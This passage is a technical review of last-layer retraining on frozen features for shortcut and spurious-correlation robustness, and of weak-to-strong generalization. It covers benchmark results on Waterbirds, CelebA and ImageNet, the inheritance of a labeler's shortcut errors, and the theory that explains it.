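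A larger group usually has more extreme examples. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. With a single feature and classes of these sizes, the boundary shifts by half the difference, or 0.7 standard deviations, toward the smaller class. Discarding 9,900 examples from the larger class removes the shift. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for groups within classes. They also show that subsampling makes no difference when the features are bounded, as in a uniform distribution, because the largest values in large and small groups are then almost equal.

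This explanation may not describe last-layer retraining in practice. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retrained heads had not reached the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of training steps. The L1 penalty in deep feature reweighting also changes the solution.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the choices directly. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

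| Data for the new head | Balancing | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused training images | Weighted sampling | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Reused training images | Subsampling | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Held-out images | Weighted sampling | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Held-out images | Subsampling | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The rows with subsampling also use the L1 penalty and averaging, so balancing is not the only difference. On held-out CelebA images, subsampling without the penalty still reached 86.0%, compared with 67.7% for weighted sampling. On Waterbirds it reached 87.7%, slightly below weighted sampling. The held-out Waterbirds images already have balanced backgrounds within each kind of bird, so there is less imbalance to correct.

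Evidence from training whole networks is also mixed. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had lower worst-group error with subsampling but higher error with weighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for a smaller network trained with weighting. But with careful tuning and early stopping, Idrissi and colleagues found that the two methods differed by only 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA.

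Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, argue that weighting can be better for last-layer retraining if the weights are large enough. They study two unequal classes rather than groups, and assume Gaussian features, a squared loss and fewer features than examples. The weight on the smaller class that makes the two error rates equal is

weight = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

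where r is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, π is the smaller class's share of the data, and δ is the number of features per example. The formula requires δ to be less than 2π. If the smaller class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, r is 4 and the weight is 7. The usual choice would be 4, which is too small.

Subsampling in this case discards 60% of the data, which raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5. When the class means are four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error of about 5.5% for the best weighting and 9.1% for subsampling. But Waterbirds has 2,048 features and about 1,200 held-out images, so δ is 1.7. The formulas do not apply there unless so many features are redundant that the effective number is much smaller.

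### Benchmark results

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the full method on the two image datasets and on two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is the set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for contradiction. The researchers used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, mean | DFR, mean |
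|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Deep feature reweighting roughly matches Group DRO on three datasets and falls three points short on MultiNLI. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits the last layer on held-out data that Group DRO uses only for tuning. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data instead, their method did worse than Group DRO on all four datasets, by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 11.9 on CivilComments. The method therefore competes with Group DRO in large part because it makes better use of the held-out labels.

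The new head also makes worst-group accuracy less sensitive to how the original network was trained. One set of training choices produced a Waterbirds network with 24.1% worst-group accuracy, and a new head raised this to 88.0%. Across the eight configurations tested, worst-group accuracy with a new head ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%.

Mean accuracy falls by about four or five points on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it falls by 0.7. These means weight each group by its share of the training data, so on Waterbirds the groups whose background matches the bird make up 95% of the mean. Average accuracy can rise when more of the test images have a conflicting background. In Le and colleagues' reproduction, half of them did, and average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 99.6% to 95.6%, while accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%.

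The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary ERM extensively and reached worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Against these baselines, deep feature reweighting gains 7 and 9 points, instead of 18 and 41. But their tuning used group labels to decide which network to keep and when to stop training, though not to fit weights. Without those labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points over four datasets.

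### Would retraining more layers help?

The head has several orders of magnitude fewer weights than the whole network. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), which proposes a variant that needs no group-balanced set, gives this as the reason last-layer retraining works with so little data. Once the features are saved, fitting the head takes less than a minute on standard hardware.

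Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network on the same balanced held-out data.

| Part retrained | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The drop to 35.6% came from training all layers from scratch, which discards the pretrained weights, and about 500 images cannot replace them. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead started from ImageNet weights and trained the whole network on the balanced set, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

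That network had not trained on the larger unbalanced datasets, so the fairest comparison is with a new head on unchanged ImageNet features, which scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Training every layer from the same starting point was slightly better on Waterbirds and 11 points better on CelebA. The experiments therefore support keeping useful features the network already has, but they do not show that changing the earlier layers is harmful in itself. A more direct test would be to continue training all layers of the task's ERM-trained network on the balanced set.

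### Texture and background on ImageNet

The benchmarks have two or three classes and known shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to make a ResNet-50 rely less on texture across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. The table includes the resulting loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
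|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New head only | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| New head only | ImageNet and stylized | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | ImageNet and stylized | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The new head fitted to stylized images alone lost 11 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. A new head fitted to both kinds of image kept almost all of the accuracy and came within about four points of the shape bias of a whole network trained on the same mixture. The network with by far the highest shape bias also had the lowest accuracy.

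Retraining the head also only partly reduced reliance on backgrounds. The researchers used photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes and fitted a head to images that combined objects with random backgrounds. When they changed the backgrounds of test images, the prediction stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a head fitted to the original photographs. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that followed the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%.

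### Is it the retraining or the balance?

Researchers later reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data could improve worst-group accuracy even when that data had the same imbalance as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested whether retraining has a benefit of its own. They varied the minority groups from 5% of the majority groups' size to equal size, separately for the original training and the retraining, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant.

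Retraining improved accuracy significantly only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it reduced accuracy when the held-out data was less balanced. A retrained head also did about as well as a whole network trained by ERM at the same balance. As the balance changed, the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the balance of the held-out data. If so, last-layer retraining is a way to get the benefit of balanced data with little compute when only a small amount of that data is available.

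On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the dataset works best with more examples from the majority groups. That may help explain why deep feature reweighting, which always makes the groups equal, trails Group DRO on MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, so differences of a point or two among the highest scores on that dataset deserve little weight.

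High scores on one benchmark may not carry over to another either. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares how methods rank on different datasets, using worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues in which deep feature reweighting had the best average performance when the shortcuts were unknown. That average is better evidence for the method than its Waterbirds score, but it does not show how well the method will work on a new task.

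## How good is a last layer trained only on weak labels?

Deep feature reweighting depends on a few hundred reliable labels. A developer who has only weak labels could still freeze the strong student's representation and fit a new head to those labels. In many experiments, a head trained this way is more accurate on average than the labeler. The improvement is much smaller when the labeler's errors follow a rule that a linear head can reproduce, and a shortcut is often such a rule.

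### AlexNet's labels on DINO's features

Burns and colleagues tested this directly on ImageNet photographs. The weak labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns features from unlabeled images. They froze the DINO networks, trained linear heads on 40,000 images labeled by AlexNet, and tested them on another 10,000. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%.

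| Frozen DINO network | Head trained on AlexNet's labels | Head trained on true labels | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both heads outperformed the labeler. The head on ViT-B/8, the better network, was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap between the labeler's accuracy and the accuracy the network's features could support.

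The DINO networks had never trained on a class label, so AlexNet's labels brought out knowledge that was only implicit in the features. This answers one objection to weak-to-strong results in language, where the model may have read questions much like the test questions, along with their answers, during pretraining. But the accuracies are averages over all images, and the experiment did not separate AlexNet's systematic errors from its random ones, so it doesn't show whether the heads corrected any shortcut.

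### Language tasks

Burns and colleagues repeated some of their language experiments with both the labeler and the student frozen, training only a new head, or probe, on each. As in fine-tuning, the students generally outperformed their labelers, but fine-tuning gave better results. Probes were mainly useful because they were fast. Two methods showed promise in probes before the researchers applied them to whole models: a loss that rewards confident predictions, and bootstrapping, which passes labels up through models of intermediate size.

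Burns and colleagues also tried several ways of limiting how much fine-tuning could change the student. One was to train a linear head on the frozen features before fine-tuning every layer, so that a poor initial head would not distort the features. Another was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each layer's weights to a low-rank matrix. Neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning with weak labels. They describe these trials as preliminary and expect that more thorough work on such ideas, including training only some of the layers, could produce much stronger results.

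The research group EleutherAI later tested probes on open models, using labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B to train Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The researchers fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of the pretrained Llama model. One was logistic regression, and the other classified each input by the labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Across 21 datasets, both generally did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, but occasionally did better. Using other layers or stronger regularization did not consistently help.

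EleutherAI also used the probes to clean the training data before fine-tuning the student. In one experiment, it dropped the 10% of examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label. In another, it replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Neither approach gave a reliable improvement.

A shortcut would make this kind of cleaning especially difficult, because a probe that has learned the labeler's shortcut agrees with the labeler on conflict examples. Those examples couldn't be found by looking for disagreements. EleutherAI concludes that anyone relying on weak-to-strong generalization needs a more reliable signal than ordinary human labels to check that it has worked. It also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

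The accuracy of a head trained on weak labels also depends on how long the model was pretrained. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained linear heads on the frozen checkpoints to predict which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from one-billion-parameter models. Heads on the earliest checkpoints did not outperform the labeler. Accuracy rose with later checkpoints and eventually leveled off.

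During pretraining, the accuracy of a separate linear probe trained on correct labels closely tracked weak-to-strong accuracy. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy and was a better predictor than pretraining loss. Some correlation is expected, because both measurements use linear classifiers on the same model and both improve as pretraining continues. The result supports the basic requirement that the right answer be linearly decodable, but it does not show whether a head trained on weak labels will rely on the core feature rather than an equally decodable shortcut.

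### Which errors does a linear head copy?

Burns and colleagues studied this question using features for SciQ, a set of science questions, from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The labeler was a linear probe that used only some of the feature entries, and the student was a probe that used those entries and others. The student could reproduce the labeler's rule exactly by giving the extra entries zero weight.

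The labeler was trained on 10,000 examples, and the student was trained on the labeler's predictions for 13,000 others. The student was hardly more accurate than the labeler. On test questions, it agreed with the labeler more often than the labeler was right, which means it had copied some of the labeler's errors.

They then replaced the labeler's mistakes with random ones, flipping correct labels until the accuracy matched the labeler's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random errors to the predictions of a probe on 300 entries. The student was about as accurate as the probe had been before the noise, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

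An example shows why a shortcut falls on the bad side of this divide. The label y is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with equal numbers of each. The background s is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time, so the average product of y and s is again 0.9. A labeler that can use only the background and minimizes squared error predicts 0.9s, with a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

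Suppose the student's representation has two entries, the background s and a perfect bird feature c = y, and we train its head on the labeler's predictions. The best fit puts a weight of 0.9 on the background and 0 on the bird feature, because that reproduces every prediction exactly. The student then has the same error as the labeler, 0.19, and gets every conflict example wrong, although a weight of 1 on the bird feature alone would have given zero error.

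*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a general account of such cases for linear heads on fixed features. The difference between the predictions of a head trained on weak labels and one trained on true labels depends on how much the student's main features can express that the labeler's main features cannot. In the example, this is the part of the bird feature that the background does not predict. The weak labels do not convey it, so the head does not learn to use it, even though the student can represent it. Label errors that do not align with the student's main features do not carry over to new examples, even if the head fits every training label.

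Xue and colleagues turned the overlap into a score that requires no true labels for the task. The score correlated strongly with weak-to-strong performance in experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 large language models. Developers could use it to compare students, but not to identify which inputs a student gets wrong.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It studies the linear head with the smallest weights among those that fit every weak label exactly. In some settings with plentiful weak labels, a student with this head classifies new examples well even though the labeler does barely better than random guessing. This can happen when the right answer stands out more in the student's features than in the labeler's.

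A last layer can therefore fit the training labels without learning the labeler's rule. With many features, it can fit isolated errors through combinations that rarely matter on new inputs. A shortcut is a worse case because its errors line up with a single feature that affects nearly every input.

### What disagreement with the labeler predicts

The result changes if the student cannot represent the background at all, because it then cannot imitate the shortcut and has to use the bird feature c. The closest it can get to the labeler's output of 0.9s is 0.9 × 0.9c = 0.81c, which has the correct sign for every bird. The student's mean squared error is (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.036, far below the labeler's 0.19.

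The mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the labeler's is about 0.154, which is also the amount by which the error fell. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, explain when this relation holds. They call the student's disagreement with the labeler the misfit and the reduction in loss the gain. Their result has the form

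student's loss ≤ labeler's loss − misfit + error term

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term.

The argument is geometric, with each possible set of predictions represented as a point. The heads available on the student's features cover a region of points, and training on weak labels finds the point in that region closest to the labeler's predictions. If the region contains the true answers and is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then moving from the labeler's predictions to that closest point also brings the predictions closer to the truth. Charikar and colleagues proved this for squared loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it to classification.

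Ordinary logistic heads do not form a convex region, because the average of two heads' probabilities is usually not the output of any single head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k heads on the frozen features, and the error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They also reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the usual training loss. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. They put the student's probabilities first, while standard training puts the labeler's first.

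They tested averages of 100 heads on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the labeler and three larger versions of GPT-2 as students. The students always had a lower test loss than the labeler. Larger students disagreed with the labeler more and had lower losses. The same pattern appeared when heads on DINO features were trained on AlexNet's labels. In that test, the ViT-B/8 student surpassed the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues obtained with a single head.

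But the measured gains were smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this gap to the assumption that some head on the student's features can give exactly the right answers. Even heads trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When the researchers replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best such head, misfit and gain matched more closely.

Misfit can be computed without true labels, but high misfit doesn't show that a student is more accurate than its labeler, because a student with poor features would also disagree with it. A misfit of zero is easier to interpret. If a head on the student's features can reproduce the labeler's predictions, the method returns those predictions and accuracy doesn't improve. Izmailov and colleagues' background probes showed that strong networks do represent shortcuts, so the two-entry student, which copied the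 background rule, is the more realistic case.

### Making the right answer more linear

If a frozen representation contains the right answer in a form that is hard for a linear probe to read, fine-tuning may make it easier to read. Burns and colleagues compared five ways of training a strong student on a subset of their language tasks. All the probes used the model's activations just before the output layer.

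| Earlier layers | Labels used for the head | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after pretraining | Weak | Below 72% |
| Frozen after pretraining | True | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | Weak | Below 78% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels, then frozen | True | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on true labels | True | 82% |

The gap between 72% and 82% shows that pretrained features do not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. After fine-tuning on weak labels, a probe trained on true labels reaches 78%, which recovers 6 of the 10 points. Training on the weak labels made the correct answer easier to decode despite their errors.

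The two rows with layers fine-tuned on weak labels use the same kind of representation, so the difference between them comes from the head. After fine-tuning, the student's features contained more information about the right answer than its predictions did. Burns and colleagues compare this to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding in networks trained on biased data.

This finding motivates their two-stage proposal, which is to "linearize" the concept, for example by fine-tuning on weak labels, and then extract it with linear probes. They hope that searching among linear heads is easier than searching among all the ways of fine-tuning a large model.

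The 78% comes from a final probe that used true labels, so it measures how much linearly decodable information the fine-tuned features contain, not how well the approach works with weak labels alone. A second stage with only weak labels would still have to find a good head among many, and Burns and colleagues don't report testing one. EleutherAI's negative results don't show whether this would work either, because its probes used the pretrained model's activations and left out the first stage.

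The comparison also doesn't show how much the weak labels contributed. Fine-tuning exposed the student to more of the task's text, which might have made the relevant features more prominent regardless of the labels. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned students to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without using people's preferences between the answers, and then trained them on weak preference labels. The extra step improved the performance gap recovered by about 10–20%. They did not measure whether it made the preferences more linearly decodable, but the result suggests a way to adapt the features without exposing them to the labeler's errors.

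### Should the student be fine-tuned before freezing?

The six-point improvement favors fine-tuning on weak labels first, but the advantage may reverse if the labeler always follows a shortcut. The closest case in the experiments with correct labels is full correlation, where the shortcut also matched every label and the Dominoes network learned almost nothing usable about cars and trucks. Labels from the background-reading labeler are worse in one respect, because the core feature contradicts them on every conflict example and training penalizes the student for using it. In fully correlated Dominoes, the core feature also predicted every label, so using it did no harm.

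A pretrained student may only need to keep a core feature it already represents, so the length of fine-tuning could matter a lot.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student whose features are also trained on weak labels. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The labeler is a linear network that cannot use the hard signals, so it is right only half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

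With abundant data, the student can reach almost zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the weak labels. This is possible because some inputs contain both the easy and the hard signal. The labeler gets these inputs right by using the easy signal, and the student learns what the hard signal means from those correct labels. It can then correct the labeler's mistakes on inputs that contain only the hard signal. In simulations, Oh and colleagues found that training the student until it fitted every label brought its error back close to the labeler's.

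This is encouraging for brief fine-tuning, but the theory does not cover shortcuts. It assumes that easy signals never point to the wrong label and that the labeler's mistakes are essentially guesses. A labeler that relies on the background is wrong in the same way on every conflict example, so there is no comparable reason to expect early training to correct it.

Simulations by Yao and colleagues also show a temporary improvement. They represent the true rule, the labeler and the student as directions in a 200-dimensional space and measure how well these align. The labeler's alignment with the truth was 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Students that started at 0.7 or higher, already better aligned than the labeler, moved closer to the truth at first, then slowly drifted back toward the labeler's level of error. Long training therefore removed part of the alignment they had gained from pretraining.

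Early stopping is hard with weak labels alone. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. If the labeler follows a shortcut, that agreement can keep rising as the student learns to copy the shortcut. A trusted set would give a better signal. A developer could save the student at several points during fine-tuning, fit a balanced head to each version, and compare their worst-group accuracies on trusted examples reserved for this comparison.

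The decisive experiment would train the last layer on labels from a labeler that always follows a known shortcut, and would include the pretrained student before any fine-tuning. None of these studies ran that experiment. Burns and colleagues measured average accuracy using labels from small models, and did not sort those models' errors by shortcut. Ye and colleagues came closer with their flipped Waterbirds labels, but those labels did not always follow the background.

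Until someone runs that experiment, the pretrained features are worth keeping even if the developer also fine-tunes. The developer can then fit a new head to either representation or to both. Using both doubles the number of weights to fit on the trusted examples, but it keeps the core feature available if fine-tuning has damaged it.

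## What happens when the weak labels carry the shortcut?

A labeler that looks only at the background is an extreme case. Many weak labelers would learn from correct labels but from an unbalanced collection of examples, so they would use the core feature and rely partly on the shortcut too. Liu and colleagues test what a strong student inherits from such a labeler. They freeze the earlier layers of both models and train only the heads:

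1. Fit the labeler's head to a small set of correctly labeled examples.
2. Use the labeler to label a larger pool of new examples.
3. Fit the student's head to those weak labels.

A shortcut can enter this procedure at two points. If conflict examples are rare in the labeler's training data, the labeler learns the shortcut. If they are rare in the pool, the student's training data contains little that contradicts it.

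A developer who cannot correct the weak labels may still be able to balance the pool. For example, pasting every bird onto both backgrounds would balance Waterbirds without anyone identifying the birds. Retraining the last layer works well on balanced data, so balancing the pool might seem a promising substitute for a trusted set.

### Balancing the pool can make the student worse

Liu and colleagues used five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-L, CLIP ViT-B/32, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16. They tested all ten pairs on four datasets with different shortcuts. In each pair, the network that was less accurate on a given dataset served as the labeler.

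| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Conflict examples in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

The gain is the student's accuracy minus the labeler's, measured on balanced test images. When the labeler had trained on balanced data, adding conflict examples to the pool usually increased the gain. When the labeler had trained on the original unbalanced data, the student still outperformed it on all four datasets, averaged over the pairs, when the pool was equally unbalanced. But the gain usually fell as the pool became more balanced. The labeler and the test images stayed the same, so a smaller gain means the student was less accurate.

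The table shows how many of the ten pairs followed each pattern as the pool became more balanced.

| Dataset | Balanced labeler: average gain rose | Balanced labeler: worst-group gain rose | Biased labeler: average gain fell | Biased labeler: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | no clear worst group | 9 | no clear worst group |

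The evidence on biased labelers is somewhat weaker than the evidence on balanced ones. About a quarter of the pairs went against the pattern on worst-group accuracy, and the ten pairs are not independent because they reuse the same five networks. The average gains were also small, at most a few percentage points of average accuracy. Still, the result is the opposite of what Hill and colleagues found with correct labels, where better-balanced data for the last layer usually raised worst-group accuracy.

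### Why balance needs correct labels

In the two-feature example from deep feature reweighting, the label y and the shortcut s are each +1 or −1, and the core feature c is a noisy copy of y. A head retrained on a balanced pool with correct labels gives the shortcut no weight and classifies 84% of every group correctly.

Now suppose that the labeler copies the shortcut with probability q and otherwise gives the true label. Its weak label, ỹ, has these average products with the two features:

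E[cỹ] = (1 − q)·E[cy] + q·E[cs] = 1 − q

E[sỹ] = (1 − q)·E[sy] + q·E[s²] = q

On balanced data E[cs] = 0, so the equations for the weights u and v separate into 2u = 1 − q and v = q. The head's score is therefore

score = ((1 − q)/2)·c + q·s

A conflict example with y = +1 and s = −1 gets a positive score only if the noise in c exceeds 2q/(1 − q) − 1. When q = 1/2, the threshold is 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds it about 16% of the time.

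| Probability q of copying the shortcut | Labeler's accuracy on conflict examples | Student's accuracy on conflict examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 69% |
| 1/3 | 67% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At q = 1/2, the student is much less accurate than its labeler on conflict examples. The labeler's errors are spread at random among these examples, but the student learns one rule for all of them, and that rule favors the shortcut.

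The problem remains even if the core feature c equals the true label y exactly. The student's weights on c and the shortcut s are then 1 − q and q, so it gets every conflict example right when q is below 1/2 and every one wrong when q is above 1/2. Balancing the pool doesn't change these weights, because the labeler's average output for any input is exactly (1 − q)y + qs. Balancing removes the shortcut's correlation with the true label, but the head is trained to fit the weak label, which the shortcut still predicts. Deep feature reweighting avoids this because its balanced examples have correct labels, so q is zero.

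The example does not explain why balancing would make a student worse. With q = 1/2 and only 5% conflict examples in the pool, the weights would be about 0.08 and 0.88, and the student would get almost no conflict examples right. Balancing raises its accuracy on them to 16%, so it helps a little here.

Balancing also adds wrong labels, which probably explains the experimental results. Suppose a labeler is right on 95% of ordinary examples and 60% of conflict examples. About 7% of its labels are wrong in a pool with 5% conflict examples, compared with 22.5% in a balanced pool, where most of the errors follow the shortcut. The extra errors may outweigh the benefit of balance if the student's representation already makes the core feature easy to use, as it probably does in a strong pretrained network. Balance can help more in the two-feature example because the core feature is so noisy that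 a student trained on an unbalanced pool relies almost entirely on the shortcut.

A developer who knows the shortcut could instead use the weak labels to balance the pool, keeping equal numbers of examples where the labeler agrees and disagrees with the shortcut. In the two-feature example with q = 1/2, this raises the student's accuracy on conflict examples from 16% to 75%. It works because this labeler is always right when it disagrees with the shortcut. If the labeler also made random mistakes, some of the disagreements would have wrong labels, and if it always followed the shortcut, there would be no disagreements to keep.

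### What the theory predicts

Liu and colleagues also derive formulas for a regression task with many examples and many core features. Each formula gives the mean squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

labeler's error = σ²γ [ p_T + (t − ℓ)²‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² ]

student's error = σ²γ [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(u − ℓ)μ_T + (t − u)Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ² + ε ]

The symbols mean the following:

- ℓ, u and t are the minority group's shares of the labeler's training data, the pool and the test data. The minority group corresponds to conflict examples.
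- σ² is the variance of random noise in the correct labels, and γ is the number of core features per labeled example.
- Group features indicate which group an input belongs to. The labeler's representation has p_T − 1 of them.
- μ_T and μ_S are the differences between the two groups' averages in the labeler's and the student's group features. σ_ξ² is the variance within a group.
- Ξ measures the similarity between the two models' group features and is zero when they have nothing in common.
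- ε becomes negligible when the pool is large.

The labeler's error and the student's error each have a part from random label noise and a part from the shortcut. The labeler's shortcut part grows with the difference between its training data and the test data. The student's shortcut part also depends on the difference between the labeler's training data and the pool.

If the two shares are equal and the pool is large, the student never does worse than the labeler. Its advantage is greatest when the two models represent the groups differently. If their representations have no similarity, the bracketed part of the student's error is 1 + (u − ℓ)²‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², which is lowest when u = ℓ.

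This follows because a fitted regression line is most reliable near the average of the points it was fitted to. Similarly, the labeler is most reliable on inputs whose group features are close to their average in its training data. A student that cannot represent those features learns the labeler's prediction at their average in the pool. The labeler is most reliable there when the pool has the same group balance as its training data.

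Liu and colleagues give an example in which the labeler's data is nearly balanced (ℓ = 0.4) but the pool is not (u = 0.1). The test data is balanced (t = 0.5), and there is no similarity. If M is the squared group separation divided by the within-group variance, ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², the terms in brackets are

labeler: p_T + (0.5 − 0.4)²M = p_T + 0.01M

student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)²M = 1 + 0.09M

The student fails to outperform the labeler if 0.08M exceeds p_T − 1, or M exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1). With one group feature, p_T is 2, so the student fails when the groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. At five standard deviations, M is 25, and the errors are 2.25 for the labeler and 3.25 for the student. A pool with the same 0.4 share would reduce the student's error to 1.

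However, the derivation appears to omit part of the variation. In a dataset that mixes two separated groups, the group features vary between the groups as well as within them, but the proof counts only the variation within groups. It uses the square of the minority share in the average squared feature, where it should use the share itself. Including the missing variation changes the errors at five standard deviations to 2.07 for the labeler and 1.32 for a student whose own features do not separate the groups. The student's advantage still shrinks as the shares move apart, but the student no longer does worse than the labeler. The formulas are therefore better evidence about what reduces the gain than about when the student does worse than its labeler.

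They also agree with the experiments on biased labelers. When the pool and the test data are both balanced, t and u are equal, so the student's shortcut part becomes (0.5 − ℓ)²M, the same as the labeler's. The student can remove some of the random noise, but it inherits all the error caused by the shortcut.

But the best pool is sometimes more balanced than the labeler's training data. Liu and colleagues simulated a labeler trained on data with a 10% minority share. When the student's features barely separated the groups, the best pool also had a 10% minority share. The best share was 34% when the student's features separated the groups as strongly as the labeler's did and overlapped slightly with the labeler's features.

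### A labeler that cannot perceive the core feature

The labeler in this theory can represent the core feature. Liu and colleagues prove that it would give exactly the right answer with unlimited labels, even if its training data were unbalanced. Its errors come from fitting noise in a limited number of labels, and without that noise both formulas would give zero.

The theory therefore describes a labeler with too little training, not one that cannot perceive the core feature at all. More examples would not help the labeler that reads the background, or a reviewer who cannot follow a program's logic and judges it by how tidy it looks. The experiments share this limitation to some extent, because all five networks had learned useful image features before they served as labelers.

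Other theoretical work suggests that a permanent error of this kind would be harder to remove. According to *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a student trained to match systematically wrong predictions can inherit a lasting error even with abundant data. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, the student inherits the labeler's error one for one in the directions it has learned. The error carries over only weakly in the remaining directions, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' account. The background of an image is prominent in most visual representations, so it is probably among the directions where errors carry over fully.

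*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) comes closer to the missing case. In the paper's setup, the right answer depends on an easy feature and a hard one. The labeler can learn only the easy feature, while the student already represents the hard one from pretraining. When trained on the weak labels, the student learns the easy feature and keeps some of the hard one, but too much training can make it forget the hard one. This supports protecting pretrained features. But the easy feature is part of the right answer, so the result does not show what happens when that feature is a shortcut that leads to wrong answers.

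### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

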